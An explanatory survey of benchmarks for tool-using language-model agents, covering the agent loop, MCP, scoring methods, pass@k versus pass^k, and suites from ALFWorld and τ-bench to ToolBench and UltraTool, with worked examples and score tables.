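# Benchmarks for tool-using language-model agents, from small fixed action spaces to large tool libraries

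## What does a benchmark for tool-using agents consist of?

A language model takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other software, so that some of the text it produces runs as a command, such as one to search a database, issue a refund or change a file. A benchmark for such agents is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models or different ways of running the same model. Agent benchmarks are harder to design than a list of exam questions because an agent's actions change what it sees next and may change the environment it acts in.

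### The loop

An agent starts with a request and a set of tool descriptions. It writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. The software around the model, usually called the harness, runs the call and adds the tool's response to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) expresses this in notation. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t is the whole history so far, (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t). *ReAct* also lets the model write "thoughts", which are free text such as a plan or a note on progress. A thought is added to the context but doesn't affect the environment, so it produces no observation. Because the agent chooses each action from the context alone, an unhelpful observation can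 harm its later choices. In a labelled sample of failed attempts at questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, 23% of the failures were traced to searches that returned nothing helpful, after which the model struggled to recover.

In this setting, a tool is a function that the agent knows only through a description, which gives its name, a line or two on what it does, and a list of its arguments. Many recent benchmarks take their tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for every data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under MCP, a developer wraps a service such as GitHub or a Postgres database in an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools in a uniform format. The agent's software requests the list of tools,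 shows the descriptions to the model, and sends the model's calls back to the server. The example in the protocol's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a weather tool named "get_weather", whose one required argument is a location. MCP is now widely used, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the post announcing that specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

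The number of tools in a benchmark can mean the size of its tool library, which is every tool it contains, or the number of visible tools, which are those whose descriptions the model is given when it chooses. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has a library of 220 tools across 36 MCP servers, but each task makes only 6 to 37 of them visible, about 15 on average, and a correct solution needs about four. The action space, everything the agent could do at a given step, is larger than either number suggests because it includes the arguments passed to each tool. A single search tool that accepts any text allows an unlimited number of actions.

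Three more terms recur throughout. The state is the information that the tools read and change. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the state is a database of users, products and orders that the agent can reach only through its tools. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every message, call and response. The horizon is the length of a task, which means little without a stated unit. For example, the reference solutions in MCP-Atlas average 9.8 tool calls but only about four distinct tools.

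### Five calls to set up a promotion

An example from the appendix to *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order of calls matters. The paper introduced SLATE, a synthetic benchmark of online-shop tasks. In the example, a seller wants a summer promotion on a water bottle, with 15% off for customers who buy two or more and a minimum purchase of $35. The promotion runs from June 1 to August 31, 2024, and needs a promo code, SUMMERTF24, for use at checkout. SLATE gives the agent a plan in words, and the agent must find the tool and the arguments for each step.

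| Tool | Arguments from the request | Arguments from earlier responses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_product_details | stock code TF-WB-2023 | none | product ID P-TF-WB-2023-001 |
| create_promotion | 15% discount, minimum quantity 2, minimum purchase $35, start date, end date | product ID | promotion ID PROMO-TF-2024-S001 |
| create_promo_code | SUMMERTF24 | promotion ID | promo code ID PC-SUMMERTF24-001 |
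| validate_promotion | none | promotion ID | none listed |
| activate_promotion | none | promotion ID, promo code ID | success |

An agent cannot write out all five calls in advance, because the last three need the promotion ID, which does not exist until the second call returns it. This pattern is also common outside benchmarks. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped sessions, so a server no longer tracks on its own which calls belong together. If a shop's server has to keep track of a basket, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. The protocol's developers report that this works better than hidden session memory, because the identifier is visible to the model, which can pass it from tool to tool.

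Now suppose the agent mistakenly enters a minimum quantity of 3 in the second call. SLATE uses a lookup table that pairs each correct call with a stored response and returns a default value for any other call. (Harmless differences in format, such as 06/01/2024 for 2024-06-01, still count as a match.) The call with the wrong quantity has no entry, so the agent gets a default value instead of the promotion ID. If it passes that value on, the third call has no entry either, and the fourth and fifth fail for the same reason, even though the agent chose the right tool every time.

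In a real shop, the same mistake would probably look like success. A minimum quantity of 3 is valid, so the software would create the promotion and return a genuine ID. The code would attach to it, activation would succeed, and customers who bought two bottles would pay full price. The validation step might not help, because it receives the promotion ID but not the seller's request. It can check that the promotion is well formed, but not that it is the right one. Tools can detect and report some mistakes. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers explain an invalid argument, such as a departure date in the past, so that the model can correct it and try again. How many later steps an error affects therefore depends both on the agent and on how the benchmark designer makes the tools respond to bad input.

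### Tasks, tools, responses and a scorer

Every benchmark of this kind has four parts: tasks, tools, a source of tool responses, and a scorer. Each task has a request and a criterion for success. In MCP-Atlas, the tool responses come from live services, which have rate limits and temporary faults. In τ-bench, they come from ordinary Python code running on a database, and in SLATE, they come from a lookup table that a language model filled in beforehand.

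The harness also affects the score, though it often comes from whoever runs the test rather than from the benchmark. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that a test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together. Two published scores for the same model may therefore differ only because the harnesses were different.

Scorers come in three main kinds:

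- A step-level metric grades single decisions, for example the share of steps at which the agent chose the same tool as the reference solution, the sequence of calls that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct.
- An LLM judge is a language model that reads the final answer or the whole trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task. In MCP-Atlas the judge compares the answer with a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain.
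- A final-state check is a program that compares the environment after the run with what the task required. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking: the check ignores the announcement and looks for the reservation in the database.

If an agent in a working shop mistakenly set a promotion's minimum quantity to 3, the three scoring methods could easily disagree. A metric that checks only tool names would give full marks. A judge that read only the agent's closing message might well pass the run, while one that checked the arguments could catch the mistake. A final-state check that covered the promotion's terms would fail the run.

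The argument for checking results rather than matching steps is older than tool-using agents. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued that comparing a program with a reference solution cannot account for the many other programs that do the same job, so they ran each program against a set of tests instead. The same problem arises with agents, since a seller's promotion is equally good whether the agent looked up the product once or twice.

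### One success in k, or k successes in k

A language model usually produces its text by random sampling, so the same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Two measures summarise repeated attempts, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues took it over from earlier work on generating code, where one working program out of many can be enough. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench, on the grounds that a customer-service agent has to get it right every time. (Even specialists slip here: Wei and colleagues credit τ-bench with introducing pass@k.)

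If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of failing four times in a row is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so its pass@4 is 99.8%. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8⁴, so its pass^4 is 41%.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, and researchers estimate it from n trials with c successes. The estimates count combinations:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

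Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With 8 successes in 10 trials, there are 210 ways to choose four trials, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. Simply raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because samples with unusually many successes raise the estimate more than samples with unusually few lower it. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, underestimates on average.

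Both measures are averages over tasks. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 80%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. The fall from pass^1 to pass^k therefore shows how much of the failure comes from inconsistency and how much from tasks the agent can't solve. In the first τ-bench results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks. If the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others.

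### Four properties and a proposed division

Wei and colleagues compare benchmarks along four properties, which also serve here.

Library size is the number of tools the benchmark contains, and they count 1,000 or more as large. For the horizon, they count a task of ten or more steps as long. Both cut-offs are conventions. The water-bottle promotion takes five tool calls, well below the threshold for a long task, and the average MCP-Atlas reference solution takes 9.8, just below it.

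A benchmark has deterministic outcomes if its tools always return the same response to the same call in the same state. Two runs of the same task can still differ. In τ-bench, for example, the database is deterministic, but the agent and a second language model that plays the customer both sample their words.

Grounded evaluation compares the agent's result with a recorded state or answer that defines success for the task. Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires enough recorded information to check the final state deterministically. The difference matters for benchmarks like MCP-Atlas, where people listed in advance the claims a correct answer must contain, but a language model judges whether an answer contains them.

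Wei and colleagues use these properties to divide the field into two groups. They describe the first as small environments, such as τ-bench and the household text game ALFWorld, which offer a few dozen predefined actions at most. These allow controlled tests of decision-making but lack the scale of real tool libraries. The second group consists of large tool-selection suites, which score single steps or rely on LLM judges, and so do not show whether an agent can complete a long plan correctly. Wei and colleagues propose this division while presenting a new benchmark meant to fill the gap, and they say only that existing benchmarks "primarily" fall into the two groups. MCP-Atlas, from the same year, fits neither description well. It has 220 tools, far more than a few dozen but far fewer than a thousand, and its typical task takes about ten calls.

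## What do benchmarks with a small fixed set of actions measure?

When a benchmark has only a dozen or so actions, the agent can see all of them from the start. Its failures therefore come from mistakes such as misreading a request, breaking a rule or forgetting a step, rather than from not finding the right tool. This kind of test is older than tool-calling chatbots, and two early examples are still in use or influential.

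### ALFWorld and WebShop

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent receives a request, such as putting a hot mug on the coffee table, and types commands to carry it out. It can use eleven kinds of command: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean, examine and inventory (which lists what the agent is carrying). If a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens" with no explanation.

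There are six types of task, all of which start with finding an object. If the mug's location is known, the mug task takes about six commands: go to the mug, take it, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the table and put it down. Otherwise, the agent first has to search drawers and cabinets. Shridhar and colleagues capped training attempts at 50 commands. The game engine tracks where every object is and whether it is hot, cold or clean, so a program can check whether the agent has reached the goal. At release, their trained agent completed 40% of the text tasks in rooms used in training and 35% in new rooms.

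An agent with eleven kinds of command still has many choices, because each command has blanks for objects and places. Filling them in every possible way gave thousands of commands per step in some scenes. Researchers still use the game in this form. For example, the prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the game to the model as ten skills with blanks to fill.

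WebShop has even fewer kinds of action. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products, on which an agent can only search for some text or click a button. Its task is to buy something that fits a written request, and the reward depends on the product it buys:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within budget) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

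Suppose a customer wants black-and-blue sneakers, waterproof and soft-soled, for under $90. The request has two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is four. An agent that buys red sneakers meeting all the other requirements earns 3/4. The type match lowers the reward for a different kind of product that shares the attributes. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free". Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success, but any product that earns it is accepted.

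Skilled human shoppers visited 11.3 pages per task on average and succeeded 59.6% of the time, against 29% for the best model. To find out where models went wrong, Yao, Chen and colleagues replaced part of the agent with a program that knew the scoring rule and tried every search result with every combination of options. A simple baseline that searched for the exact words of the request and bought the first result succeeded on 9.6% of tasks. When the program made the choices after the same search, success rose to 85.4%, so most of the difficulty lay in choosing among the results.

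### τ-bench: tools, a policy and a customer

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, adds a written policy and a customer to talk to, which the household game and the mock shop lack. Its retail domain has 15 tools and 115 tasks, and its airline domain has 13 tools and 50 tasks. Seven of the retail tools change the database, for example by cancelling an order or exchanging an item. The other eight look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The model's context always includes the policy and all the tool descriptions. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

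The tools enforce some of the policy. For instance, the exchange tool returns an error if an order has not been delivered. The agent has to enforce other rules itself. More than 24 hours after booking, an economy passenger can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check this, so an agent can cancel the booking even when the policy forbids it.

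The language model that plays the customer was originally GPT-4. Its instruction, which is hidden from the agent, describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept. The model receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it controls when the conversation ends. Its wording varies between runs, so the instruction has to specify every preference that could affect the outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities.

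The score for an attempt is the product of two yes-or-no checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The value of r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money she could save in two different ways. The agent passes only if it makes the correct return and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can phrase the conversation as it likes and look up as many records as it likes, because lookups leave the database unchanged. A pass doesn't prove that the agent followed every rule, however. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change, and an agent that makes the right return without asking still passes. (Some of the recorded targets were also wrong, a problem for a later section.)

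### One task from request to verdict

The first retail task shows how an agent can choose sensible tools and still fail. The customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order and wants to exchange its mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and its smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is available, he will take one without a backlight. According to his hidden instruction, he also wants everything handled together. The target is a single exchange covering both items.

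Yao and colleagues published the full record of GPT-4o's attempt. Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". He prefers not to give his email address, so the agent finds his account by name and postcode, as the policy allows. After he describes the keyboard he wants, the agent looks up the order and the 20 versions of the keyboard, and correctly reports that his first choice is out of stock. Rossi chooses the version without a backlight and confirms, and the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. The call succeeds, the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and he is due a $3.17 refund to his credit card.

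Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the only suitable one in stock, gets his consent and calls the exchange tool again. This time the tool returns an error, because an order awaiting an exchange no longer counts as delivered. The agent hands the case to a human colleague and wrongly notes that the order still counts as delivered.

The agent made seven tool calls. Both exchange calls named the correct old and new items, but the agent made the first one too early. Under the policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, and the agent must collect all the items before using it. The final database shows an exchange of the keyboard alone, while the target exchange covers both items. The benchmark gives no partial credit for the keyboard, so r_action is 0 and the attempt fails.

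### Where the failures come from

Yao and colleagues examined one GPT-4o attempt at each retail task and traced 36 failures, including Rossi's case, to the agent. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, though it had usually picked the right kind of tool. In one such case, it couldn't work out which desk lamp in the catalogue matched the customer's preferences. Another 25% were wrong decisions like the premature exchange, and in 19% the agent completed only part of a multi-part request.

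Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt to see how much the agent relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. In the airline domain, where the rules on baggage, fares and membership levels are more arbitrary, its rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% there, probably because it could hardly apply the rules even when it had them. Although the two domains look similar, the airline score therefore depends far more on following written rules.

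### τ²-bench: a customer with tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can use tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has them. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a mock phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't turn airplane mode off itself, so it has to work out the problem, ask the customer to change the setting and interpret what the customer reports.

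A program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a check that it is gone. For airplane mode, the function turns the mode on, a tool call turns it off, and the check confirms that the phone is connected. Combining faults gave 2,285 possible tasks, of which Barres and colleagues selected 114. The program confirms that each reference solution works and that the problem persists until the last step. The score depends only on the checks at the end, so an agent may repair the phone in a different order from the reference solution.

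Telecom was the hardest of the three domains at release. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks but only 34% of telecom tasks. To learn why, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, including those for the phone. This raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person through the repair. Scores also fell as the number of required actions grew, with or without a customer.

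### τ³-bench: tools hidden in the documents

In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, the third version of its τ-bench benchmark, with corrected tasks, a voice test and a banking domain. Agents did worse when they had to speak (Sierra, 2026). Voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Text models that answered without a reasoning stage completed about 54%, and those that reasoned first completed about 85%. Many of the voice failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address and so couldn't identify the customer.

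The banking domain departs furthest from the original design, because the agent no longer sees all its tools. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks written around a collection of 698 documents covering products, procedures and internal rules. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents. To use one of those, the agent must find the page that mentions it and pass the tool's name and arguments to a general-purpose calling tool. Tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls, ranging from 1 to 33, and draw on about 19 documents each. The scorer again compares the final database with a target.

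In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

At release, the best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the files. Shi and colleagues then varied how the same model got its information. It succeeded on 32.7% of tasks when they gave it exactly the documents each task needed, but on only about 12% when they put the whole collection, and therefore every tool, in its prompt. Making everything visible therefore doesn't remove the problem of finding what matters. Searching was clearly a problem, but even with the right documents supplied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on only 39.7% of tasks.

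### Scores since release

The table compares early results with those of one recent model, Kolibri-1 from the German company Aleph Alpha. Kolibri-1 is useful here because Aleph Alpha published its scores for all four domains. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page recorded these scores in October 2026.

| Domain | Tools for the agent | Tasks | Leading score at release | Kolibri-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
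| Retail | 15 | 115 | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 69.9% |
| Airline | 13 | 50 | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76.7% |
| Telecom | 13, plus 30 for the customer | 114 | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 94.7% |
| Banking | 14, plus 51 to discover | 97 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, 2026) | 38.1% |

Telecom was the hardest domain in 2025, but its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another. The highest telecom score on LLM Reference's page is 95.3%, from June 2026, and it exceeds Kolibri-1's score by less than one additional solved task would add.

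The banking domain still separates some models. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. That is 13 points above Kolibri-1 and twice the best score at release. Some of the increase since release may come from the test set-up, since Claude Opus 4.5's score in the original experiments ranged from 17.8% to 24.7% depending on its search tool. Banking is less useful for ranking the leaders. Grok 4.6 scores 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 50.5%, so the top three are within one task of each other out of 97.

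Retail and airline scores are harder to interpret. Kolibri-1's 69.9% in retail is below the 74% that GPT-4.1 achieved in 2025, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the tasks and the simulated customer have changed over time. In airline, some of the shortfall from a perfect score is due to faulty tasks rather than the models. 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults, according to Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Princeton has also stopped adding new models to its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

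A single τ-bench score is hard to interpret without its domain. Steel's ranking, last updated in April 2026, lists Step-3.5-Flash first with 88.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 62.9%, but it combines developers' self-reported figures with entries from the official leaderboard.

### What a short tool list buys, and what it leaves out

The main benefit of a short tool list is that researchers can change one thing at a time. They removed the policy in τ-bench, the customer in τ²-bench and the need to search in τ³-bench, and each time the change in the score showed how much that part mattered. Such experiments are harder to interpret with a large library, because an agent may also have failed because the right tool never reached its prompt. A short list also makes the target database easier to define, since a designer with 15 tools can foresee most of the ways an agent might change the data.

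The number of tools is a poor guide to how hard the choices are, though. An agent in WebShop has only two kinds of action but must choose among over a million products. GPT-4o's most common failures in retail were errors in tool arguments and in what it told customers. These environments lack the scale of real tool libraries, as Wei and colleagues point out, but that does not make them easy, and some of their tasks are long, such as a banking task that can take 33 calls.

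Benchmarks with a small fixed set of actions largely leave out the search for a tool. When Rossi asked for an exchange, the agent had one tool for exchanging delivered items and could see its description. It didn't have to find out whether such a tool existed, or choose among several with similar names from different suppliers. The banking domain tests part of this skill, but it has only 65 tools, and documents written for one bank explain when each tool applies.

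Showing the agent every tool also becomes expensive as the list grows. In the original retail tests, input text made up 96% of the cost of running the GPT-4o agent, mainly because the prompt included the policy and the descriptions of just 15 tools at every step.

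## What do suites with thousands of tools measure?

A prompt can hold fifteen tool descriptions but not sixteen thousand. In 2023 and early 2024, several research groups built benchmarks around large collections of tools, and each had to decide how to narrow the collection to the few tools a request needs. Some used a search program, while others chose a short list themselves and showed the model only that. Later papers usually quote the size of the full library, which is the same under either method.

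Most tools in these suites are APIs (application programming interfaces), functions that a program or web service offers to other software. Each API counts as one tool here.

### API-Bank: a search tool for a pool of 73

For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first interviewed more than 500 people about what they wanted from tool-using models. Some would connect two or three tools, few enough for a model to read every description, while others would connect hundreds, so the model would have to search. The benchmark therefore has three levels: calling a known tool, finding and calling a single tool, and planning a series of calls while finding a tool for each.

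When the model has to search, it starts with one tool, API Search. It enters a few keywords and gets back the description of the closest matching tool, and it must search before each call to another tool. The tools are working programs with databases behind them. A call counts as correct if it reads or changes the same data and returns the same result as the call that human annotators recorded.

GPT-4 made 64% of calls correctly when it knew the tools and 37% when it had to find a single tool. It scored 70% on the planning level, which is surprisingly high for the hardest of the three levels, but that level has only 50 dialogues. GPT-3.5's score fell across the three levels, from 59% to 39% to 22%. Failed searches made up 68% of GPT-4's errors.

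API-Bank's test set has 73 tools, 314 dialogues and 753 calls, or 2.4 calls per dialogue, and only 100 of the dialogues involve a search. Wei and colleagues list API-Bank among the benchmarks with more than 1,000 tools, but that figure fits only its training set, for which language models invented 2,138 tools. Cost helps explain why the test set is smaller, since a hand-written dialogue cost $8 and a machine-written one about $0.10. The larger suites all rely on language models to write most of their tasks.

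### APIBench: one call, matched by its syntax tree

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced APIBench, a collection of 1,645 calls that each load a machine-learning model from one of three public hubs (Hugging Face, TorchHub or TensorFlow Hub). GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each call, such as one for a way to turn recorded speech into text, and was instructed not to name the call. The model under test answers with a single call. In the basic version, the prompt contains no documentation, so the model relies on what it learned in training. In other versions, a search program adds the best-matching document it finds to the prompt.

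The scorer compares syntax trees instead of running the call. A syntax tree represents the structure of a piece of code. For a function call, the function is the root and its arguments are the branches. If a user wants an image classifier and the reference solution loads one called DenseNet-121, the scorer checks for the function (torch.hub.load), the repository (pytorch/vision) and the model name (densenet121). It ignores the argument "pretrained", because the function works without it.

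| Call | Matches the reference? | Gives the user a working classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True) | yes | yes |
| torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet169', pretrained=True) | no | yes |
| torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121') | yes | no, because the network loads untrained |

The call in the middle row loads a sibling of the reference model that does the same job. If the database lists the sibling, the scorer records a wrong choice of tool. If it doesn't, the scorer records a hallucination, which Patil and colleagues define as a call that matches nothing in the database. They knew about this problem. By their count, more than 40 models could classify an image, and the DenseNet family alone has four versions. They still preferred matching to running the code because testing the output can't easily establish that two such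 calls are equivalent.

Without documentation, GPT-4 got 39% of the calls right on TorchHub, 20% on Hugging Face and 18% on TensorFlow Hub, where 79% of its answers were hallucinations. Gorilla, a much smaller model that Patil and colleagues had trained on such requests, got 59%, 72% and 84% on the same three hubs. The real gap on Hugging Face is probably larger, because the scorer there checked only whether GPT-4 had named the right kind of task.

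### ToolBench: 16,464 web APIs

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, the largest of these suites, from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish web services. (An unrelated 2023 benchmark with 232 APIs is also called ToolBench.) They gathered 53,190 APIs, tested them, and dropped those that failed, responded slowly or returned junk such as a web page's source code. This left 16,464 APIs from 3,451 services.

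ChatGPT then wrote the requests. Qin and colleagues showed it the documentation of a few APIs and three sample requests by human experts, and it invented new requests along with a list of the APIs that each would need. There were three kinds:

- Single-service requests use several APIs of one service. ChatGPT wrote about 87,000.
- Category requests combine two to five services from one of RapidAPI's 49 categories, such as finance or weather, with at most three APIs from each. There were about 85,000.
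- Collection requests combine services in the same way from one of RapidAPI's 500 or so collections, which are narrower groups and can cut across categories. There were about 25,000.

Qin and colleagues used these groupings because services picked at random from the whole marketplace rarely fitted into one sensible request. Some combinations were still strained. In one example from the instructions to ChatGPT, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, so they need cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston.

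ChatGPT also produced the solutions. It could call the APIs it had been shown, receive their real responses, and end the attempt by giving an answer or giving up. At first it worked step by step, as in ReAct. Qin and colleagues saw that an early mistake could lead to a loop of faulty calls, and that ChatGPT explored only one approach.

They replaced this with a depth-first tree search. The model proceeds step by step until it finishes or gives up, in which case the program returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there and prompts it for something different. The search ends with the first complete solution. In the cat example, two of the three hotel functions are marked "deprecated", so an agent that got nowhere with one of them could go back and try another. A standard version of the search also ranks several candidate steps at each point. Qin and colleagues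 left this out because it needs many extra model calls and the first candidate generated usually ranked highest anyway. Without ranking, a model that never gives up behaves exactly as it would under ReAct.

ChatGPT solved 35% of requests with ReAct and 64% with the tree search. More attempts explain part of the gain, since repeating ReAct until it had cost as much as the tree search raised its rate to 45%. This kind of backtracking suits lookups, but an agent that has already exchanged a customer's keyboard can't go back to the previous step.

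Qin and colleagues kept 126,486 successful solutions as training data. They report 469,585 API calls in all, just under four per solution.

In the main test, each model received the short list of APIs from which ChatGPT had written the request, so no model had to search all 16,464. For the category and collection requests, the list had at most 15 APIs. With tree search, GPT-4 solved 71% of requests, ChatGPT 65%, and ToolLLaMA, a small model trained on the ToolBench solutions, 67%. Vicuna and Alpaca, two open chat models of the time, solved none. ChatGPT also judged which requests were solved.

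Only one run used the full library. A search program picked five APIs from the whole collection, and ToolLLaMA worked with those instead of the supplied list. Its success rate was 67.3%, against 66.7% with the list. Qin and colleagues attribute this to duplicates, because the search often found APIs that did the job better than the listed ones. The result is encouraging for search, but it casts doubt on the idea of a correct list. The lists can also be too long. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024) reports that ToolBench's reference solutions include irrelevant tools, so three experts had to pick out the right ones before the study could score tool choice.

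Researchers still use ToolBench, but seldom in its original form, partly because some of its web services no longer work. *ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to write its own search queries over a large pool of ToolBench's APIs, with a language model simulating the APIs' responses during training. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included ToolBench's recorded calls in a larger collection, searched it for cases where one tool's output became another's input, and built new and longer tasks from those links.

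### MetaTool and UltraTool: choosing without calling

Most benchmarks in 2023 tested whether a model could fill in a tool call and use the result. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* that this skipped the earlier decisions of whether to use a tool and which one to choose. They took 390 tools from OpenAI's list of ChatGPT plugins and had language models write 21,127 user requests for them, varying the user's mood. In one request, a user who feels down wants a summary of a YouTube video.

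The test of whether to use a tool has 1,040 requests, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). The model sees no tools and answers yes or no. In the test of which tool to use, the model gets a list of about ten candidates, according to *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026). Some lists contain the right tool and the tools with the most similar descriptions. Some contain tools suited to a type of user, such as students. Others leave out the right tool, so the correct answer is "none". The remaining requests need two tools. Huang and colleagues paired the 15 most popular tools and generated five requests for each of the 105 pairs.

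The model doesn't write any tool arguments, and no tool runs. The usual scoring rule requires the chosen tools to match the recorded ones exactly. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) still applied this rule in August 2026. To make the rule fair, Huang and colleagues merged tools with similar functions so that each single-tool request had one right answer. This removed the duplicates that had made ToolBench's lists unreliable, but a real marketplace contains many such duplicates.

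Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, objected to writing requests around randomly chosen tools, so their benchmark, UltraTool, starts with the requests. Experts wrote requests from their own fields, and GPT-4 added variations and complications. GPT-4 then planned a solution to each request without reference to any tools, and afterwards created the tools the plan still lacked. After manual merging and correction, UltraTool had 5,824 requests and 2,032 tools. Each tool is what Huang and colleagues call a skeleton, with a name, a description and a list of arguments but no program behind it.

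UltraTool tests six skills separately, with 1,000 requests for each. The model must write a plan, identify which steps lack a suitable tool, design the missing tools, decide which steps need a tool, pick a tool for each step from a list of eight, and fill in the arguments. GPT-4 averaged 75% on the English version.

In every test after planning, the model is given the correct plan, and when it fills in arguments it also gets the correct tool names. This shows which skill is weak, but not how a mistake, such as picking the wrong tool, would affect later steps. The score for an argument depends on how many characters would have to change to turn the model's value into the recorded one. This allows for differences in wording, but an order number with one wrong digit would also lose very little credit.

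### A large library and a short list

The table shows how much of each library reaches the model.

| Suite | Tools in the library | Tools visible per question | Calls per task | Who narrows the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 73 | a few, or one per search | 2.4 per dialogue | the model, in 100 of 314 dialogues |
| APIBench | 1,645 | none or one | one, not run | a search program, in some runs |
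| ToolBench | 16,464 | at most 15 for multi-service requests, 5 in one run | about four | the designers, or a search program in one run |
| MetaTool | 390 | none, or about ten | none (the model names one or two tools) | the designers |
| UltraTool | 2,032 | eight when choosing a tool | a multi-step plan, not run | the designers |

Only API-Bank has the model write the search itself, and it has the smallest library. In most of the other tests, the model chooses from a short list that the designers drew from the library. Picking the right tool out of eight doesn't show that a model could find it among 2,032. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool Savvy*, which introduced a benchmark for tool search, also criticizes tool-use benchmarks in general for relying on such short lists.

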